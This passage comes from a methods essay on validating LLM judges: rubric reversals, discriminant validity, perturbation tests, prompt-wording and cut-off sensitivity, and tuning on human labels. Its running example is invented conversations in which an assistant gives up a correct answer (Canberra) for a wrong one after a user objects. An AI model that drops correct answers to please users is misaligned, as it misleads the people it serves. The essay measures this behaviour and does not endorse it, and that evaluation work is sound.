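| Reversal | The assistant's first answer was correct, the user disagreed and gave a reason, and the assistant's latest answer is wrong. |

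The paraphrases need careful wording. "The assistant backs down" would be a poor one because it could include hedged replies that the base criterion does not clearly cover. If the verdict changed under that wording, the change might be correct.

The reversal changes the condition about the user's reason because the judge is most likely to overlook it. Replacing "is wrong" with "is still correct" would be a weaker test, since a judge that looked only at the last answer would pass it on these conversations. The correct verdicts are:

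| Conversation | Base and paraphrases | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given; Canberra, then Sydney | Yes | No |
| User cites an atlas; Canberra, then Sydney | No | Yes |
| No reason given; Sydney both times | No | No |
| No reason given; Canberra both times | No | No |

Only the first two verdicts should change, so only conversations like those two count towards sensitivity. The other two show whether the judge returns "yes" too often.

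Suppose a judge ignores the user's reason and says "yes" to every change from a correct answer to a wrong one. The researcher tests it on 100 conversations. In 40, the assistant changes a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects without giving a reason. In 5, it does so after the user gives a reason, and in 55 it keeps the correct answer. With the base criterion, the judge makes 5 mistakes, so its accuracy is 95%. With the reversal, it still says "yes" to the 40 conversations without a reason, so its sensitivity, as Uyar defines it, is 0 out of 40.

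The test needs no new human ratings if the researcher builds the conversations in pairs. Adding "My atlas says Sydney" to the user's message turns the first kind of conversation into the second, so the researcher knows the correct verdict for each in advance. Real conversations are messier, so a good result on constructed ones is a minimum requirement. The researcher should also run the judge several times with the base criterion to see how many verdicts change by chance before attributing changes to a paraphrase.

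Ten conversations would be enough to expose a failure as serious as that of the judge above, which changes none of its verdicts. Suppose instead that a judge gets the base verdict right in 50 conversations where the reversal should change it, and changes its verdict in 45 of them. Its sensitivity is then 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

If the judge fails, the researcher can let it reason before answering, try neutral labels, or ask it three separate questions and combine the judge's answers in code. The questions are whether the first answer was correct, whether the user gave a reason, and whether the latest answer is wrong. With this third option, the researcher can reverse the criterion by changing one condition in the code, which the judge's prior cannot override. The judge still has to recognise a reason when the user gives one.

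## Whether the new score differs from general quality

A judge that passes a test on constructed conversations can still mostly score overall quality on real ones. Good replies tend to be good in several ways. An assistant that knows a subject well is more likely to be right, explain itself clearly and keep its answer when a user objects, so a score for overall quality will correlate with human labels for any of these. Discriminant validity, a part of construct validity, concerns whether scores for different properties really differ.

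*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes a benchmark of long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A rule that ignored the text and used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer matched the human rating 68.1% of the time. Three LLM judges that read the answers matched it between 65.0% and 71.6% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule. The judges may have applied the criteria properly, but their agreement with these ratings can't show that they did.

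### A table of properties and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table that correlates scores for several properties, each measured by at least two methods. Scores for the same property from different methods should correlate strongly, which they called convergent validity. Those correlations should also be higher than the ones between scores for different properties, because otherwise the scores don't distinguish the properties.

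Suppose people and a judge score 200 conversations from 1 to 5 on firmness, correctness and politeness. In every conversation, the assistant starts with a correct answer and the user objects without giving a reason. Firmness uses the scale from the Prometheus example, where 5 means keeping the answer and 1 means giving way. Correctness covers every claim in the last reply, so an assistant that sticks with Canberra can still lose marks for a wrong date. The table gives invented correlations for two judges, one sound and one failing, that differ only in how they score firmness.

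| Human score | Firmness, sound judge | Firmness, failing judge | Correctness, either judge | Politeness, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Politeness | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The sound judge passes. Its firmness score correlates at 0.75 with people's firmness score, more than with their scores for anything else. Suppose also that its own firmness and correctness scores correlate at 0.50, and people's at 0.60. Both correlations are below 0.75, as the test requires.

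The failing judge's firmness score correlates at 0.80 with people's correctness scores. If it also correlates at 0.95 with the judge's own correctness scores, it is a correctness score labeled as firmness. The judge's 0.48 would still look respectable if the researcher reported it alone, since G-Eval averaged 0.514 on SummEval.

Partial correlation puts this in one number. It measures how closely people's firmness scores *h* and the judge's firmness scores *j* agree once we remove what both share with correctness *c*, as people score it:

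$$r_{hj\cdot c} = \frac{r_{hj} - r_{hc}\,r_{jc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hc}^2)(1-r_{jc}^2)}}$$

For the failing judge, the numerator is 0.48 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0, so correctness accounts for all of its agreement with people about firmness. For the sound judge, the numerator is 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.48, and the partial correlation is 0.67.

A partial correlation above zero doesn't prove that a judge measures more than correctness, though, because controlling for noisy human correctness scores removes only part of the correlation that correctness produces. Suppose those scores correlate at 0.9 with true correctness, and the judge tracks only true correctness. If $r_{hc}$ and $r_{jc}$ are still 0.60 and 0.80, the judge's correlation with the firmness labels will be 0.59 and its partial correlation 0.23.

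Matched pairs avoid this problem by holding the other properties fixed. Here are two possible last replies to the user who doubts Canberra:

- "Sorry for the confusion. It's Canberra, founded in 1813."
- "Sorry for the confusion. It's Sydney, founded in 1788."

Each reply is equally polite and makes one true claim and one false one (Canberra dates from 1913). The reply that keeps to Canberra should get a much higher firmness score, but a judge that only counts errors will give both the same score. People should check that the paired replies match in general quality, because some raters will think a wrong capital is worse than a wrong date. The test also needs pairs that differ only in correctness, such as "Canberra, founded in 1813" and "Canberra, founded in 1913". Both replies in such a pair should get the same firmness score.

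Using another LLM judge as the second method saves money, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmarks with graded criteria, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities. When Jev was confidently wrong on these benchmarks, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

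### Changing one property of the text

A perturbation test damages the text in one respect and keeps the criterion the same, unlike the reversed rubrics described earlier, which change only the criterion. The score for the damaged property should fall, and scores for unrelated properties should stay the same.

Hu, Gao and colleagues ran the largest early test of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024; NLG is natural language generation). They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect of a summary sometimes correlated better with human ratings of a different aspect than with ratings of the same one. To find out why, they read about 300 papers and arranged 11 common aspects in a tree where, for example, readability includes coherence. They designed 18 edits, each meant to harm one aspect and the broader ones that contain it.

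Hu and colleagues applied every edit to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 made most of the edits from handwritten examples, and simple rules made the rest. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5 on one aspect at a time and wrote a short analysis before each rating. Forty annotators checked a small sample to see which aspects each edit affected. With detailed definitions, their majority verdicts matched the intended effects in 94.4% of cases.

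The next table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, using detailed definitions. Brackets show the aspect that each edit was meant to harm.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (grammaticality) | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Sentences swapped (coherence) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
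| Uncommon phrases (simplicity) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Facts that conflict with the source (non-contradiction) | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Unsupported details (non-hallucination) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

When the facts changed but the grammar didn't, GPT-3.5's grammaticality score still fell by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as its non-contradiction score. Swapping sentences hardly affected any score, even coherence. But GPT-3.5 wasn't just giving one overall score, since uncommon phrases lowered the simplicity score and almost no others, and spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality about three times as much as coherence.

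More detailed definitions helped only a little. Hu and colleagues wrote five versions of each definition: default, simplified, detailed, one that only restated the criterion's name, and one that described each score from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5's scores were nearly the same with all five, though the shorter definitions made its scores for different aspects more alike and the longer ones made the intended score drops somewhat larger. No version reliably prevented the unintended drops. Even with no criterion, GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions, which suggests that this is its default behavior rather than a misreading of the definition. Definitions did matter for uncommon terms such as "non-hallucination", which fits what Murugadoss and colleagues found for less standard criteria.

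GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the right scores but worse at leaving the others unchanged. The first Prometheus did worst on both and barely distinguished between the aspects. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the judge to use only the stated criterion, having it list problems before scoring, having it check its own evaluation, and giving it the definitions of the other aspects. None of these helped consistently.

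These models date from 2023, and the texts were short and in English, so the figures can't be used to predict how a current judge would perform. The method is still useful and is easy to apply to the running example. The researcher can take conversations in which the assistant keeps to a correct answer and add spelling mistakes, remove the polite phrases or insert a wrong date. The firmness score should not change. Then the researcher changes only "Canberra" to "Sydney", and the score should drop. If the wrong date lowers firmness by 1.5 points and the switch to Sydney lowers it by 2, the judge is largely scoring correctness.

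### How rubric scores relate to the overall verdict

Many rubrics ask for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the verdict follows from the scores. Their judges compared chat replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then chose an overall winner, all in one call. Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression to each judge's output:

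$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \beta_k f_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison *i*, $f_{ik}$ is the score on criterion *k*, $\beta_k$ is the weight that best fits the data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict the scores don't explain. In a second version that added squares and products of the scores, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B they explained 29% with reasoning and only about 10% without.

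Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges don't follow their own rubrics. This is probably partly true, but the method exaggerates the problem. The judge was prompted to weight the criteria differently for each task, so no single set of weights would fit its scores even if it followed the prompt perfectly. Depending on the setting, between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's judgements also had no readable score, which may have added noise.

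The five scores were also nearly interchangeable, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. If a researcher adds a sixth criterion to such a rubric, its score may well duplicate the other five. However, the models compared ranged from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4. A very weak model is worse in almost every way, so human scores for these replies, which Feuer and colleagues didn't collect, might have been highly correlated too.

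The evidence from newer judges is more favourable. In *JudgeProfile* by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), 21 open-weight judges, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared 50,013 pairs of replies. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate calls, picked the reply with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed on 85.9% of attributes, leaving out two small judges that mostly chose whichever reply came second. If attribute judgements merely repeated the overall preference, these pairs of judges would have disagreed about nearly every desirable attribute.

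That average includes only comparisons in which both judges gave the same answer in both orders, which was 22% of the comparisons where they preferred different winners. With a single order, agreement falls to 69.5%. Agreement was also much lower for some important attributes. With all 21 judges included, those who preferred different replies agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. Guessing would give about 50%. So current judges can often tell attributes apart, but their judgements of correctness may still partly reflect their overall preferences.

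Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute in its overall choice. The estimates were stable when they split the data in half, but differed a lot between judges. For instance, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness, and Gemma-4-31B did the same with following instructions. Fitting new weights to each dataset's labels, without changing the judges or their attribute judgements, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

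What counts as "general quality" differs between judges. If an adapted judge scores overall quality instead of the new property, a judge that gives more weight to empathy might not lower the score of an assistant that gives in kindly, and a judge that gives more weight to correctness might lower the score for any factual mistake. The researcher should therefore repeat the tests after changing the judge model.

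### When the properties really go together

High correlations don't prove that the new score only measures general quality, because the properties may really go together. In the running example, an assistant that gives way adds a false claim to its reply, so firmness and correctness should correlate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) requires low correlations only between traits that are unrelated in theory. For related properties, the right benchmark is the correlation between human scores on the same texts.

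GPT-3.5 failed that comparison in Hu and colleagues' preliminary study. Most of the correlations between its scores for different aspects of SummEval summaries were significantly higher than those between human scores. GPT-4 agreed with people much better, with an average correlation of 0.632 against GPT-3.5's 0.515. But it seemed to confuse the aspects even more, so better agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge separates the aspects better.

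The strongest recent comparison is more reassuring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether judges that grade essays show more halo than trained people. Halo is the tendency of an overall impression to spill into separate scores. Sunkavalli estimated it by fitting a model of essay quality and rater harshness, and then correlating what was left over in the scores for different traits. A first comparison, which used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the people, suggested that judges had more halo. When both graded the same English essays, the result reversed:

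| Essay set | Judges, median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli reasonably treats the question as still open, because the halo values depend heavily on how they are calculated. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only people. But there is no good evidence here that LLM judges are worse than people. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which compares reviews of feedback to students, the human reviewers' scores were also more closely related to one another than the LLM's.

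Low correlations don't prove validity either. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) scores texts on six dimensions with a panel of five judges. The correlations within its two groups of dimensions range from −0.11 to 0.21, and the paper concludes that the dimensions capture distinct signals. They may, but random scores would be just as weakly correlated. Only agreement with human ratings on each dimension can rule out the possibility that the judges' scores are random.

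Human labels, like the judge, can fail to separate a property from general quality. HelpSteer2 is a set of assistant replies that people rated on several attributes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that its correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 with overall helpfulness, which means helpfulness accounts for 88% of the variance in the correctness ratings. A judge that measured only helpfulness would match those ratings very well, so they can't show whether a judge measures correctness in particular.

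The researcher can learn more from labels like these by concentrating on texts that score very differently on the two properties. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) uses this idea in a measure called CorrGap. It separates texts with similar human scores across properties from texts with very different ones, then compares how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores in each group. If the judge separates the properties, the correlation should be about equally strong in both groups. The paper reports that dependence between properties is widespread in LLM judges. In the running example, the useful conversations are those in which a polite, otherwise accurate assistant gives in or a rude, careless one keeps its answer. A random sample may contain few of either, so the researcher should look for them or write them.

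### Whether to score each criterion in a separate call

When a judge scores five criteria in one call, it can make later scores match the ones it has already written. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this. When Sunkavalli tested separate calls on six cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. This was an exploratory test on one set of essays, but the effect is large.

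Separate calls made less difference in other studies. Feuer and colleagues found that they changed the scores a lot but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with both separate and combined calls, and their main findings stayed the same. With either method, the judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven graded benchmarks. Separate calls cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo directly, so separate calls could have reduced it without changing these results.

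The judges that Hu and colleagues tested scored one aspect per call, but they still gave lower grammar scores because of factual errors. Separate calls can keep one score from influencing another, but the judge still reads the whole text each time, so the same general impression can affect each score. Separate calls are most useful when a rubric has several related criteria or when the texts are long, like the coding records that Peng and colleagues tested.

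The adapted judge in the running example scores only firmness, so the question of separating scores arises only when the researcher adds correctness and politeness for comparison. Each score should come from a separate call, because scoring all three together could make firmness look like correctness. It also helps to ask, in another call, how good the reply is overall. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses a similar control for rubrics, checking that their criteria differ from generic statements about quality. If the firmness score correlates with the general score about as strongly as with a second run of itself, the new criterion has added almost nothing.

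## How wording, scale and cut-off move the result

Even if a judge follows its criterion and separates it from general quality, its results can depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the scores and the cut-off for "yes". Two researchers who agree exactly on what "giving way" means might make these choices differently. Unlike the changed rubrics discussed earlier, they don't change what the criterion means, so ideally they wouldn't affect the results.

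### Twelve prompts for one definition of harm

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how the wording of a judge's prompt affects results on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The judge decides whether each of a model's replies to these requests is harmful. Zhang wrote 12 prompts that all defined a reply as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Half told the judge to check each claim separately, and half asked for one overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang worded each of these four combinations in three ways, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied all 12 prompts to the same replies from six models.

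| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from surface rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek's rate varied by 24.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 20.4 to 28.7). Most of that variation came from surface wording. The third wording gave DeepSeek its highest rate in all four combinations, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

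The models' ranking was more stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.89 between prompts. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every prompt, but whether GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt.

The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The harassment rate didn't vary, but the judge found no harmful replies in that category, so this doesn't show that its verdicts are robust. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone can move the average rate by about 10 points. The average over the six models varied by about 12, so most of the instability probably comes from copyright. Zhang's definition also fits this category poorly. A model that prints a page of a novel has done what the user asked, but it is odd to call that page "actionable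 information". A definition that covered such cases might have made the wording matter much less.

As Zhang stresses, the study has no human labels, so it shows that the prompts give different results but not which prompt is right. DeepSeek's true rate could be near 13%, near 38% or somewhere else.

### Rewording compared with repetition

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), like the study by Weng and colleagues, separated the effect of rewording from changes that occur when the same wording is run again. It tested 25 judges on two wordings of each request and ran each wording twice. The table shows how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repeats.

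| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better reply | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages leave out cases where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts, because a noisy judge has less agreement to lose. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence inside an agent system instead of through a direct connection, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss of agreement from rewording also fell, from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge had become less reliable.

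The five-point scale explains much of the loss on coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the original score changes were by one point on the scale. This is another reason to use a yes-or-no label in the running example. But nobody independently checked that the paired wordings call for the same judgement, so a few of the changes may be justified.

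People are sensitive to wording too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave ten human annotators and five judge models the same paraphrased instructions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.80 for the people and averaged 0.40 for the judges. When the judges received identical prompts, it averaged 0.89. A closely related measure gives only 0.63 for the people, so their advantage over the judges may be smaller than the kappa values suggest.

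In the same study, the stability of rankings depended on the task. Across five wordings, Kendall's tau for the rankings of four models was 1.00 on one set of conversations but 0.18 on the correctness of short answers, where GPT-4o ranged from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 items, and a few changed verdicts can reorder models with similar scores. The wording hardly affected the judges' correlation with human scores, which was at most 0.02 higher with the best prompt than with the default. A researcher who checks only that correlation could easily miss how many individual scores depend on the wording.

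### Scale length, score descriptions, direction and cut-off

Scale length determines how fine a distinction the judge can report. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the two groups' average scores using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's *r*, falls when one group is consistently harsher. The correlation was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. They recommend 0–5, but the differences are small, and 0–10 did best on one of the six benchmarks.

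Their results also show that scores on different scales aren't always interchangeable. After rescaling, Mistral-7B's scores for the same chat replies on the three scales had an intraclass correlation of only 0.479. Some of that disagreement is random variation, because the judge ran at temperature 1. Still, a cut-off of 4 out of 5 can't simply be converted to 8 out of 10.

The score descriptions determine where each level begins. If the rubric for the running example describes a 3 on its five-point scale only as "wavers", one judge may give a 3 to any reply that apologizes, while another may give it only to a reply that presents both cities as possible.

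Reversing a finished score is easy, as in the Prometheus example, but the order in which the prompt lists the scores can still affect the judge. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores and 22–28% of DeepSeek-V3's, although each number kept its meaning. Some of those scores might have changed anyway if the same prompt had been run again.

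The effect of order also differs between models. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the score descriptions in a Prometheus-style prompt so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored order would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% and the last 16.8%. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

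The cut-off turns a score into a yes or a no. In this invented example, two judges score ten replies from 1 to 5, where 5 means the assistant gives way completely. The researcher counts any score of 4 or more as giving way.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Judge B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

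The judges rank the replies identically, and both their Spearman and Pearson correlations are 1. But judge A reports that the assistant gives way in 20% of the replies, and judge B reports 50%. With *n* replies, scores $s_i$ and a cut-off *c*, the rate is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge c]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Judge B has an offset of 0.8 relative to judge A, meaning that its scores are higher by that amount on average. Here the difference is the same for every reply, so it has the same effect as lowering judge A's cut-off from 4.0 to 3.2. Three of judge A's scores lie between those values, which accounts for the extra 30 percentage points. If nearly every reply scored close to 1 or 5, the same offset would hardly change the rate.

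### When a ranking is enough

A constant offset in the judge's scores does not change which of several replies scores best or how assistants rank by average score. But it does matter for a claim that an assistant gives way in 20% of conversations, or for a rule that discards every item below a fixed score, because both require the absolute scores to be right.

An offset can also reverse the order of two assistants compared by their rates. Suppose all of one assistant's replies score 3.5, while half of another's score 4.5 and half score 1. With a cut-off of 4, the first assistant gives way in 0% of its replies and the second in 50%. With a cut-off of 3, the first gives way in 100% and the second still in 50%.

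Real judges often have large offsets. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human labels on nine panels sampled from public benchmarks. The table gives the range of exact accuracy for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The last column shows how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others, where available.

| Panel | LLM judges | Human rater |
|---|---|---|
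| RiceChem, chemistry answers (yes or no) | 76.1–79.2% | – |
| HealthBench, health replies (yes or no) | 70.4–79.6% | – |
| ELLIPSE, learners' essays | 14.1–29.8% | 51.4% |
| FED, single dialogue turns | 57.7–60.6% | 63.8% |
| FED, whole dialogues | 46.7–56.9% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, assistant replies | 39.2–54.6% | – |
| LFQA, long answers | 65.0–71.6% | 55.4% |
| USR, replies on given topics | 58.8–65.6% | 61.7% |
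| USR, persona-based replies | 57.8–60.6% | 72.6% |

On six of the seven graded panels, all three judges gave lower scores on average than people did. The difference was largest on the essays, where 36.3% of the human labels were a 4 or a 5, compared with at most 4.2% of each judge's scores. A researcher who applied a cut-off of 4 to these judges' scores would conclude that hardly any of the essays were good.

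Rao and Callison-Burch suggest, but haven't tested, that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubrics leave out. For example, one of the essay rubrics describes the top level of grammar as native-like, and a judge might take that more literally than a teacher would.

Part of an offset can also come from how the human labels were rounded. In the study, 46.8% of the essay labels were averages exactly halfway between two levels, and these were rounded up. Another model in the study, Perplexity's Decider, scored the essays 0.46 levels too low on average against these labels. The gap was 0.23 levels against the unrounded averages and almost zero against labels rounded down.

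Accuracy can again be misleadingly high for a judge that always gives the same answer. On HelpSteer2, such a judge would be right 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the three LLM judges. Researchers should therefore report a rank correlation and the offset alongside accuracy, and check any cut-off against human labels.

### Whether to trust a single verdict

A rate can be fairly accurate even when many of the verdicts used to calculate it are wrong, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. This doesn't help a researcher who uses each verdict separately, for instance to remove conversations from a dataset.

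Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which verdicts are risky without using human labels. They study panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges that choose between two options by majority vote. For each item they measure how evenly the panel is split (*U*), how uncertain the individual judges are or how far they depart from what the others' answers predict (*C*), and how much the judges' probabilities shift when the answers swap places or the rubric changes (*S*). They convert each measure to a percentile, *z*, and combine them:

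$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\right]^{1/3}$$

One item in the study has percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 0.794. The panel's verdict on it was indeed wrong.

On five benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong for 19% to 37% of items. Keeping only the half of items with the lowest risk scores reduced the error rate from 34.3% to 19.5% on human preferences between chatbot replies, and from 23.0% to 6.2% on multiple-choice questions. The advantage over simpler methods is modest. The average error rate in the low-risk half was 14.7% with this method and 17.4% with a measure based only on the panel's average probability.

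The method can also catch some errors that the whole panel makes. In one case, every judge preferred the reply that people had rejected, but the risk score was 0.967 because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to swapping the replies. But if a panel makes the same mistake confidently under every condition, its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. In the running example, people should first check the verdicts that change between wordings, then a random sample of the stable ones.

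### What several prompts can fix

Averaging over several wordings reduces the error that comes from any one of them. If *K* prompts score reply *i*, the average is

$$\bar{s}_i = t_i + b_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct score, $b_i$ is the error the judge makes under every wording, and $w_{ik}$ is the extra error from wording *k*. If the extra errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of five has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.22. Averaging does not change $b_i$. But the extra errors come from a single model and may be correlated, as Subasic and colleagues acknowledge, so five prompts may help less than this.

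Repeating one prompt is a poor substitute for varying it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two judges compared replies to ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. The reply that won most often differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Xu and colleagues found that ten runs with one order of score descriptions achieved only 8% of the improvement in correlation with human judgments that came from ten different orders. Three different orders achieved about two thirds of that improvement for the judges that benefited.

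Voting can make the improvement look larger than it is. Subasic and colleagues compared averaging over five prompts with accepting a score only when more than half of the prompts agreed on it. On one dataset, the correlation with human scores was 0.54 with averaging and 0.63 with voting. But voting drops the items with no majority, which are probably the hardest. When they kept those items and gave them the average score, the correlation was higher than with plain averaging on one dataset and lower on the other two.

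A researcher can also report the range across prompts. For DeepSeek V3 in Zhang's study, the report would give an average harmful rate of 26% over 12 prompts, with a range of 13% to 38%. The range is not a confidence interval for the true rate, and it can only grow as the researcher adds prompts, so the report should say how many there were. The researcher should also choose the prompts before seeing any results, to avoid picking a flattering set.

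Adding other judge models may not remove shared error either. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined judges by taking their median verdict, the result was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. In the running example, if the researcher counts "My teacher said it was Sydney" as a reason but the judge doesn't under any of five wordings, the five verdicts will agree but be wrong.

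## Tuning an adapted judge on human labels

Human labels can reveal a mistake that a judge makes under every wording, and the researcher can also use some of the labels to change the judge. There are five common ways to do this:

| Method | What the researcher learns from the labels | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among prompts | Which finished prompt agrees best with people | The text of every prompt |
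| Adding examples | Which labelled texts to include in the prompt | The criterion and score descriptions |
| Automatic prompt search | The wording of the instructions, and often the examples too | The inputs and the output format |
| Rewriting the rubric | The text of the criteria and score descriptions | The rest of the prompt |
| Regression over several judges | How much weight each judge's score gets | The judges themselves |

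None of these methods retrains the judge model or supplies an input it lacks. A tuned judge is a new instrument $M_{J,r}$, so agreement figures for the old prompt don't apply to it.

### Cheap changes and labelled examples

The simplest way to use labels is to compare a few prompts and keep the best. If one label is rare, the researcher should compare the prompts by balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy.

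*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested several changes worth including in such a comparison. It used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge scores four replies from 1 to 10 and is right only if it gives the best reply the highest score, without a tie. Lail and Markham wrote a one-sentence criterion for each of five categories, such as maths and safety, before collecting any data. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

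| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One score per reply | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with the criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Mean of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Mean of eight, with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Mean of eight, with a scored example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Mean of eight, with both | 82.6% | 6.8 |

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did even better with eight scores and the criterion, reaching 85.8% at a relative cost of 1.3. Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. If a coin toss had settled half the ties correctly, GPT-5.4 would have reached about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Averaging is therefore most useful for ranking replies and may add less to a yes-or-no label.

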